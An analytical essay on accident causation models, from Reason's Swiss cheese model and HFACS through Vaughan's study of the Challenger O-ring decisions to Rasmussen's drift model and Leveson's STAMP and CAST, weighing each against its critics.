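Reason and Wreathall first drew the model on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason put holes in them. The planes came from the nuclear industry's principle of "defence in depth", which means placing several layers of protection between a hazard and the public. In the version that Reason published in 1990, the planes were the five elements of production, with the decision makers at one end and the defences at the other. A line passing through holes in all five planes represented an accident.

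This drawing made it look as though a bad decision could do harm only by leading to an unsafe act. Larouzee and Le Coze describe how Reason corrected it after reading more accident reports, including those on Challenger. A 1993 version has a second path directly from managers' decisions to the defences. In the air service, the untested alarm lies on this path, since the cut disabled it whether or not the pilots made a mistake. Reason later wrote that unsafe acts by front-line staff were common in accidents but not essential.

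Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 as examples of the second path. The astronauts made no error that contributed to either accident, and both resulted from management decisions before launch. This classification depends on treating the astronauts as the front line, but the model has no rule for deciding who counts as front-line staff. If the managers who approved a launch also count, their approval looks more like an active failure.

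Reason tried other layouts. In 1995 he published an upright drawing with double-headed arrows for feedback between the levels of an organization, but it did not catch on. A drawing in his 1997 book has a row of defences above a triangle, in which causes lead up from the organization through the workplace to unsafe acts. It also shows the second path. The book also has a simpler drawing of only the defences and their holes.

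The simple version of Reason's model became the best known. In 2000 Reason was writing for doctors, who knew less about the subject than people in aviation or nuclear power, and he drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, had suggested the comparison in the early 1990s. Reason explained that, unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in defences keep opening, closing and moving, and that an accident usually happens only when the holes in many layers line up for a moment. In the text, he still described both paths: latent conditions can make errors more likely, for example through fatigue or understaffing, and they can leave lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. The picture showed neither path, so anyone who saw only the picture would not learn where the holes come from.

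### HFACS, a coding scheme for the holes

Shappell and Wiegmann admired Reason's model but complained that he never defined what the holes were in everyday operations, which made the model hard for investigators to use. To address this, they developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They built the original scheme from more than 300 American naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the army, the air force and civilian agencies. HFACS has four levels. The source for the categories in the upper two is a 2025 review, *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*.

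| Level | What investigators record there |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people doing the work |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of those people and their surroundings, such as mental fatigue or poor communication |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, inappropriate plans, failure to correct a known problem, violations by supervisors |
| Organizational influences | The organization's use of resources, its culture and its processes |

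An investigator starts from the accident and works upwards. In the air service crash, the missed descent is an unsafe act and the poor teamwork is a precondition. Pairing two novices for a difficult flight is unsafe supervision, and the budget cut is an organizational influence. Once investigators have coded many accidents the same way, they can count which categories come up most often and spend their safety money accordingly. *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths* (2025), a study of chemical storage accidents, lists uses of the scheme outside aviation in coal mining, shipping, construction, the chemical industry and railways. The later section on tests covers how consistently different people apply the categories.

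HFACS encourages investigators to look beyond the pilot, but it also narrows Reason's model. It has no level for defences, so a coder would have to record the silent alarm as somebody's unsafe act or as an organizational decision. Its four levels also leave out regulators and outside manufacturers, which Reason's account of latent failures could cover. Shappell and Wiegmann also use each slice to represent a level of human failure, whereas in Reason's 2000 drawing each slice is a barrier between the hazard and its victims.

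### Dominoes again?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticized Perrow, is equally critical of Reason. She argues that his Swiss cheese model is Heinrich's domino model with slices of cheese in place of the dominoes. In her view, it treats an accident as a chain in which each failure leads directly to the next, assumes a single root cause, overemphasizes human error, and neglects the wider system and causes from years earlier.

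Hopkins rejects all of these charges. When one defence fails, the next will normally stop the accident, whereas a falling domino knocks over its neighbour. Reason's fuller drawings show several organizational causes at once, the conditions behind human error, and weaknesses that lie dormant for years. Larouzee and Le Coze add that Leveson mistakes the unsafe act for the last event in the drawing, when the last event is the accident itself.

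Hopkins is right about what Reason wrote, and it is hard to see how Leveson could have missed the point about dormant causes. But Leveson's complaint has some basis in how other people present the model. Shappell and Wiegmann describe four levels of failure, "each influencing the next", with the crew's unsafe acts as the last of the causes. That sounds like a chain, though not one in which each link guarantees the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the domino and Swiss cheese models together as "chain-of-event" models.

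Leveson also says that the model assumes barriers are independent. Hopkins replies that real barriers often depend on one another and that this is not the model's fault. This reply fits Reason's text, in which one decision can weaken many defences. It fits the 2000 picture less well, because the slices there are separate, with nothing connecting them. Someone estimating risk from that picture could easily make the engineer's mistake in the example above.

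### Too linear?

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel sorts accident models into three classes. In simple linear models, such as the domino model, one event follows another. In complex linear models, which he says include Reason's Swiss cheese model, latent conditions and unsafe acts combine along a line, and prevention means strengthening the defences. In systemic models, causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker agrees with Hollnagel that the Swiss cheese model is too static, and fears that people who think this way will check each component separately and never look at how the whole system behaves.

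Larouzee and Le Coze answer that Reason's model is systemic because it covers the whole organization, including senior decision makers. They think it shows the influence of senior people better than some rival models do. This only partly answers Hollnagel, who uses "systemic" to mean that causes and effects feed back into each other, while they use it to mean that the model covers the whole system. A better answer is that Reason did include feedback, both in the information channels he described in 1990 and in the arrows of his 1995 drawing. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that, as far as they know, the model's critics deal only with the 2000 Swiss cheese version.

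Choosing one class of model for everything may also be unnecessary. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023) follows Hollnagel's classes but argues that different models suit different systems. A model that represents interactions well may be poor at showing the order in which things happened.

Dekker objects, more philosophically, that the Swiss cheese model is a product of the world view of Descartes and Newton, in which every effect has an equal cause and complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future. He says that disasters can grow out of small, ordinary things, and that nobody can know enough about a workplace to predict them. Hopkins replies that Newton's third law does not mean that causes are equal to their effects. A finger on a trigger exerts a tiny force and can still kill someone. On prediction,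 Hopkins returns to his point that prevention requires knowing only the necessary causes.

Dekker also distrusts after-the-fact explanations, because people who know the outcome judge the participants too harshly. Hopkins accepts this when the purpose is to assign blame, but he thinks hindsight is valuable for prevention because it reveals things the participants could not see. He seems to overestimate its value, since knowing how an accident ended can also lead investigators to exaggerate how clear a warning was. They may then recommend that people watch for a signal that will be just as hard to notice next time.

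### Too vague?

Several critics have called the model vague. Shappell and Wiegmann complained that nobody had defined the holes. Others say the drawing does not show how organizational, local and individual factors are connected, so users have to work out for themselves what counts as a slice or a hole. Larouzee and Le Coze treat this looseness as part of the model's strength, because engineers, managers, doctors and regulators can all use the picture to discuss an accident without first agreeing on a theory.

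That defence is weaker if they understand the picture differently without knowing it. Perneger (2005) found roughly this in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. Thomas Perneger, a Swiss health researcher, recruited people at a conference on health care quality and through related websites. He showed them the 2000 drawing with its labels hidden and asked them to tick the statements that fitted it. He analysed only the answers of the 85 people who said they knew the model quite or very well. Nearly 90% of them rated it quite or very useful.

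Most respondents knew that a slice represented a barrier and that plugging a hole would make patients safer. But only 48% recognized the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's harm. Only 31% identified an active error as one of the holes, and 33% said that a hole could represent a latent error. Fewer than a third saw that adding a slice would also improve safety.

On average, the respondents gave 15.3 correct answers out of 23. Perneger compared this with the 11.5 expected from random guessing, which makes their score look better than it was. He counted a wrong statement left unticked as a correct answer, and 12 of the 23 statements were wrong, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12.

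The survey is limited because the respondents chose to take part, nobody had shown that the questionnaire was reliable or valid, and Perneger judged the answers by his own reading of the model. He also admits that Reason's changes to the model between 1990 and 2000 make some of the confusion understandable. In the 1990 drawing, for example, unsafe acts had their own plane, whereas in 2000 they were holes in the barriers. Still, most respondents worked in quality management and thought they knew the model. If two thirds of them did not connect the holes with latent errors, the picture conveyed Reason's main point about management poorly.

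Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that commercial rivalry explains some of the criticism, since many people who write about accident models also sell consulting. Reason and Wreathall sold it too, through a firm whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum. Such motives may explain why the argument has been so heated, but they are not evidence for either side.

The most serious scientific weakness of the Swiss cheese model is that no crucial experiment could refute it, as Reason conceded in a 2006 report written with Hollnagel and another colleague. He added that he had never meant it to be a scientific model of that kind. Any accident fits the model, because investigators can always describe whatever went wrong as a hole, and almost any organization has some weakness for them to find. Reason had worried as early as 1997 that the search for distant causes had gone too far. His 1990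 proposal about general indicators is easier to test, because researchers could score organizations in advance on training, procedures and maintenance, and then see whether those with the worst scores later had more accidents.

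## Vaughan on Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Reason explained how a decision in an office can weaken a defence, but he said less about why people who can see the weakness carry on. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan took up that question in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Staff at NASA, the American space agency, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals that later failed. Vaughan argued that they had studied the damage after successive flights, rather than ignoring it, and had each time convinced themselves that it was safe to fly again.

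### The joint and its seals

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to keep the burning gas in. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked.

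Ignition also bent the steel and widened the gap, so the rubber had to spring outwards quickly to follow the metal. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) identified the immediate cause as the failure of the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster.

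### How the damage became acceptable

Vaughan reconstructed the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. In Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, she describes a sequence of five steps that kept recurring:

1. A test or flight produces a signal of danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the problem.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

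If the shuttle returned safely, people took this as further evidence that they had been right to accept the problem, and they judged the next problem against it.

The Rogers Commission's technical record begins with a test in 1977, when Thiokol used water to pressurize a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had expected pressure to close the joint, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not think this mattered much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it did and recommended a redesign. NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims, thin metal strips that tighten the joint. In September 1980 NASA judged the design adequate, and the shuttle first flew the following April.

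The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned away from a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion found in a joint between booster segments before the Challenger accident. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into jets, and NASA later changed the putty. But this case does not fit Vaughan's sequence very neatly, because Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.

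In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, illustrates all five steps. It came back with erosion in two joints, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal. Marshall decided that the problem was no reason to delay future launches. Headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. That flight launched in April and came back with more erosion.

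People had started by asking why gas was reaching the rings, and now they were asking how much rubber it could burn away. The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches was about 5%. Later tests raised the 0.095 figure to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared this with the 0.053 inches lost in 1981 and claimed a safety factor of about two and a half. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this kind of reasoning. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, quotes Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack.

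One of NASA's own precautions made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, workers blew air into it to check that the rings were sealing, and the air made holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure in stages, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol understood the connection, but they wanted the higher pressure because the putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressure.

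Flight 51-C took off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and in one of them heat reached the second ring, which had never happened before. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

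That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second ring had held but was also damaged. Mulloy placed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious unsolved problems, on all later flights. The engineers then concluded that the air test on this joint had used too little pressure to reveal a bad ring. NASA raised the pressure, and Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

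Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later asked Mulloy why he still trusted the calculation for the segment joints when it had failed so badly for the nozzle. He replied that the calculation assumed a ring that had sealed, and that the segment joints were already getting the stronger air test. His answer was coherent, but it explained away the one result that should have made everyone doubt how well they understood the seals. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a better joint.

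### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall to the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers. That evening, 34 people in three places joined a conference call, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Boisjoly described the black soot from flight 51-C. The engineers also had laboratory results on how well the rubber stayed in contact with moving metal. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the test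 ended after ten minutes.

Their case had an obvious weakness because soot had also got past a ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy pointed to two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature, 31°F according to Mulloy's testimony to the Rogers Commission, but no minimum for the joints.

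Mulloy did not accept the recommendation. He recalled objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that a 53°F limit might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning, but added that he would not launch against the company's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. They relied on two arguments from the earlier decisions to accept damage: the first ring could lose three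 times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and the second ring would hold if the first did not.

When the conference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials at the top two levels of the shuttle programme never heard about the dispute, and neither did the launch director, who testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready. That night its engineers instead tried to prove that the joint would fail, which they could not do.

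They might have made a better case with the data they already had. The participants looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, and saw damage at both 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission also looked at the flights without damage, and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above did. This comparison is slightly biased against the cold flights, because all four took place after NASA had raised the air-test pressure in the joints between segments. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold flights had damage in these joints and only two of the 11 warm ones did. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the six damaged ones only about one time in 90.

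Aerossurance cautions that it is unclear how much of this information anyone had gathered in one place by that night. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F, and broke apart 73 seconds later.

### Gambling or following the rules

The Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. The Commission also criticized Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer.

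Vaughan began with a similar view. She studied corporate crime and wanted an example of misconduct by an organization that was not seeking profit. More than a year into the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and concluded that none had broken the rules. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, Winter 2025–26), she recalls going to the archives expecting "amoral, calculating managers" and finding something completely different. She says the Commission misunderstood how NASA's managers made decisions because it did not understand the language they used.

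Her main examples concern ordinary words with special meanings at NASA. Feynman was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and later found a NASA document, written before the first flight, that explained it. The shuttle was experimental, so some risk would always remain, and engineers had to state before each launch whether they accepted it. Commission members also took "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it. According to Vaughan, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after that review.

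Vaughan is persuasive about the vocabulary but less so about the rules. A 1980 Marshall letter, quoted by the Commission, defined a constraint as an open problem that remained in force until staff had solved it or had good reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. In his reviews, Mulloy asked the easier question of whether the damage was still within past experience. NASA also required managers to report constraints to the second-highest level of the programme, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. It found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any flight review.

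Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misrepresenting Ray's 1977 memo, in which he called the option of "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. But the Commission quotes the memo correctly in its chapter on the history of the joint. It also quotes a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". There was more open conflict in the early years than her correction suggests.

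Vaughan's central claim is that managers and engineers sincerely believed the seals were safe enough. They could have believed this even if they also broke some reporting rules, so breaking those rules would not show that managers knowingly gambled with lives. Mulloy discussed the damage at reviews, ordered a history of it and imposed the constraint himself, which would be odd for someone trying to hide a danger.

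### The culture of production and structural secrecy

The five steps describe how people came to accept the damage. To explain why they kept accepting it, Vaughan adds the "culture of production", shared assumptions that make compromises between safety, cost and schedule seem a normal part of the job. She traces this culture partly to the White House and Congress, which had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle's success by its efficiency. NASA responded by speeding up the launch schedule. She also traces it to the engineering profession, whose members learn to expect tight budgets and to respect rules and rank.

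One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. He was dealing with what looked like the bigger problem, and nobody had to order him to put money before safety. NASA halted flights for faults it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the O-ring problem seemed too ambiguous to justify stopping the programme.

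Her third element, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the booster project stepped in. The term means that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but those at the top might spend ten minutes on two pages. After flight 51-C, for example, Marshall cut an 18-page analysis to a single chart, which did not mention temperature. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests, and outside safety experts visited only occasionally.

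The order in which the evidence arrived also made it harder to interpret. In *System Effects*, Vaughan distinguishes three kinds of misleading signal. Mixed signals came when a flight with damage was followed by several without, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Weak signals came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold before flight 51-C. Routine signals were so frequent that people took them as evidence that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

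Vaughan exaggerates when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer told investigators that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. Their ignorance supports her claim that information was lost as it moved up the hierarchy, but it also makes structural secrecy harder to tell from ordinary secrecy, in which managers keep bad news to themselves.

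### Culture or power

Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan should have explained the launch decision in terms of power rather than culture. Managers under pressure to keep to a schedule overruled engineers who told them to wait, and he thought that calling this a shared culture makes it sound as if everyone had agreed.

Vaughan answers that for years everyone had agreed. The engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the charts and risk assessments that justified earlier launches. She accepts that the pressure was real, but thinks it worked mainly by shaping what engineers and managers considered reasonable. She also considers the role of power. She blames politicians for the budget cuts, and in *System Effects* she criticizes the Commission for failing to mention that managers used their power over engineers to stifle the engineers' views.

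Some of Vaughan's evidence fits Perrow's explanation as well as her own. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan quotes this as an example of engineers' respect for hierarchy, but it also fairly plainly describes someone without power. The two explanations seem to apply to different periods. Normalization explains well why engineers and managers accepted the damage together for years, and why the managers thought they had good arguments on the last night. But the engineers had changed their minds by then, and four managers reversed the recommendation without asking them to agree, which is hard to explain without considering power.

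The other main objection is that engineers had protested long before that night. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the result would be a catastrophe. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He also told others on the seal team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem.

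Vaughan replies that Boisjoly and Ray both regarded the boosters as an acceptable risk until the teleconference. She adds that "catastrophe" was NASA's routine term for the worst category of failure, which covered more than 700 parts of the shuttle, so readers of the memo would not have found it alarming. Boisjoly's testimony and memo support her first point. He told the Commission he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning within the range of past experience, and his memo asked for a dedicated repair team but did not ask NASA to stop flights.

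Her second point is weaker. The memo also refers to "loss of human life" and to Boisjoly's "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and neither phrase sounds like an entry in a tracking system. Ebeling fits her argument even less well, because he did want to stop. He admitted that he had not told the right people, which may be why his view barely appears in the official decisions. A historian who relies on those decisions will tend to find more agreement than there was.

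Allinson objects on moral grounds that the word "mistake" trivializes a choice to risk other people's lives. He thinks managers who hear urgent warnings should pass them on even if the rules don't require it. One can accept Vaughan's explanation of why a decision seemed normal to the people who made it and still hold them responsible. Deciding when an organization's conduct amounts to misconduct requires other tests.

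### What counts as normalization of deviance

Vaughan uses the phrase more narrowly than is now popular, since people often apply it to any bad habit or broken rule. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour which outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". In the O-ring case, the first deviation was technical. The rings behaved in a way the design did not allow for, and people then revised what they considered acceptable. Columbia Magazine blurs this by describing the deviations as departures from safety protocols. On Vaughan's account, the protocols contributed to the problem, because staff who had followed every procedure felt sure they had done enough.

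Vaughan's account implies four conditions for the normalization of deviance. There must be an earlier standard, such as the expectation that gas would not touch the O-rings. Departures from it must recur. People must accept them repeatedly, with each acceptance making the next easier, and they must come to see the departures as normal. A technician who skips a check once to get home early, and hides it, meets none of the last three conditions, and neither does a company that knows its product is dangerous and conceals the evidence.

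Even with these conditions, normalization can be hard to tell from learning. Engineers working on any new machine find surprises, investigate them and often conclude correctly that they are harmless. The shuttle flew with many accepted anomalies, most of which never destroyed anything. Vaughan (2006) notes in *NASA Revisited* that her book predicted another accident. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of accepted damage from falling foam, confirmed the prediction. But the book did not identify the foam, and such a general prediction cannot help an engineer decide which anomaly to worry about.

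The O-ring record suggests one way to tell them apart in advance. Engineers who are learning about a machine should get better at predicting what it will do. By mid-1985, Thiokol had lowered its estimate of the maximum erosion from 0.090 inches to 0.070, while a ring from flight 51-B had lost 0.171 inches. The briefing to top officials that July covered the damaged ring but left out the comparison with the prediction.

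## Leveson's STAMP and safety as a control problem

Thiokol's engineers learned something about the seals from every damaged flight, but little of it reached the officials who could have grounded the shuttle. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory, thought of such cases as problems of control. In his account, each level of society passes instructions to the level below and is supposed to get information back, and accidents happen when either flow goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticized both Perrow and Reason, based STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) on his work.

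### Rasmussen and the drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes the control of a dangerous process as a stack of levels. Governments pass laws, and regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules. Company managers turn the rules into policies and plans, and at the bottom workers run the process itself. Logs, incident reports and safety reviews carry information back up the levels. Each level tends to have its own academic specialists, from lawyers at the top to engineers at the bottom, and Rasmussen complained that too few people studied how the levels affect one another. The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management and management faster than the law.

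Rasmussen pictured everyday work as taking place inside three boundaries: bankruptcy for the company, more work than the staff will accept, and unsafe work. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, while workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push work towards the third boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid. The two pressures turn these variations into a steady drift towards danger, while campaigns for a "safety culture" push the other way.

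This picture made him suspicious of explanations that blame accidents on "human error". Nobody follows written instructions to the letter in normal work, and civil servants have done so deliberately as a form of strike. After an accident, investigators can therefore almost always find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise. He drew a tree of causes that began with separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, explains why the ship was nose-down. Zeebrugge was not the Herald's normal route, and at high spring tides the loading ramp there could not reach the ship's upper car deck. The usual solution was to fill the forward ballast tanks, which lowered the bow. Each decision dealt with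 a local problem, and Rasmussen thought that people in separate departments could hardly have seen how their decisions would combine.

He was probably right about the ramp and the ballast tanks. But the managers who laughed at the request for a door light did not need to understand the whole system to see the danger, because their captain had described it to them. Rasmussen's evidence for the drift has the same weakness as Turner's, because the court reports he cites, on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant, all concern disasters.

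Rasmussen and the Swedish researcher Inge Svedung turned the levels into a diagram called an AcciMap. The analyst divides a page into horizontal bands, usually six: government, regulators and associations, company management, operational management, the events and actions of the accident, and the equipment and surroundings. The analyst then puts each cause in the band where it arose and draws arrows to show what contributed to what. On an AcciMap of the Herald accident, the missing door light would go in the bottom band and the managers' refusal to pay for it would go three bands higher, with an arrow from the refusal to the missing light.

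Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, regards this framework as the most sophisticated of several attempts to add levels to a chain of events. She objects that each level still contains a chain and that the framework gives analysts little help in choosing what to include in it, and she wants a model of the controls themselves.

### Constraints, commands and feedback

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and cannot be found in any one part. Leveson's 2004 article on STAMP, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, gives the example of a valve. An engineer can test a valve alone and say how reliable it is, but nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

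Since safety depends on how parts interact, Leveson describes it in terms of safety constraints, which are limits on the behaviour of the whole system. For the shuttle's boosters, one constraint was that hot gas must not escape through the joints. Constraints can conflict. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency. In STAMP, an accident happens because the existing controls did not enforce a constraint well enough.

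The control structure is the hierarchy meant to enforce the constraints, from legislators and managers down to operators and machines. Commands pass down the hierarchy as laws, budgets, standards, work instructions and electrical signals, and feedback returns as inspection reports, test results, complaints and sensor readings. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, because the operators need to know what the designers assumed. For example, the designers of early heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. The safety analysis needed to be checked again when doctors began to implant pacemakers in children.

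A controller is anyone or anything that issues commands. Leveson adopts the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's idea that every controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the results, and a model of what it controls. A household thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a built-in assumption that the room warms up when the boiler is on. That assumption is a very simple process model, the controller's picture of the system's state and how it will respond. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

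A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or false. At Three Mile Island, the misleading indicator light led the operators to believe the relief valve was closed, and much of what they did next would have been reasonable if the valve had been closed.

STAMP's users sort unsafe commands into four types. Suppose that a computer runs a chemical reactor, adding a catalyst to start the reaction and cooling water to stop it from overheating:

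1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The computer never turns on the water.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The computer adds catalyst while the cooling system is out of order.
3. The controller gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer adds the catalyst first and the water afterwards.
4. The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long. The computer shuts off the water while the reaction is still giving off heat.

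A perfectly good command can also go astray, for instance if a valve jams or a subordinate never receives the message.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A reactor of this kind had an accident in England. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

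The gearbox may well have been low on oil, but that did not cause the overheating. The computer, the alarm and the relief valve all worked as designed. Freezing the controls was a sensible response to most faults, but it was dangerous at that moment. A second computer with the same instructions would have done the same thing. The plant needed a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor, which the programmers could have enforced by always opening the water valve first. Leveson uses Perrow's term "system accident" for such cases, although Perrow meant accidents in which several failures interact, and this one involved no failures that mattered.

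Because of such accidents, Leveson insists that reliability and safety are different properties. She defines reliability as the probability that something will do what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that often breaks down, but always turns red when it does, is unreliable but safe.

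Engineers sometimes have to choose between reliability and safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. Similarly, operators who depart from their instructions are unreliable in the engineer's sense, but they sometimes prevent an accident by doing so.

Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This is true in general but easy to take too far. A train can stop when a signal breaks, but an aircraft over the ocean has no safe state to fall back on, so its passengers depend on reliable engines. Her criticism of researchers who use the term "high-reliability organizations" is also partly about what "reliability" means, since they chose those organizations for seldom having disasters, not for meeting specifications.

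### The steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. The analyst works roughly as follows:

1. Identify the hazard and the constraints that should have kept it under control.
2. Draw the control structure and write down what each controller was responsible for.
3. Set out the proximate events.
4. Examine the physical system and ask why the equipment and physical barriers did not enforce the constraints.
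5. Move up the control structure one level at a time. For each controller, record what it did or omitted to do, what feedback it had, what its process model was, and the circumstances in which it acted.
6. Look for poor communication and coordination between controllers.
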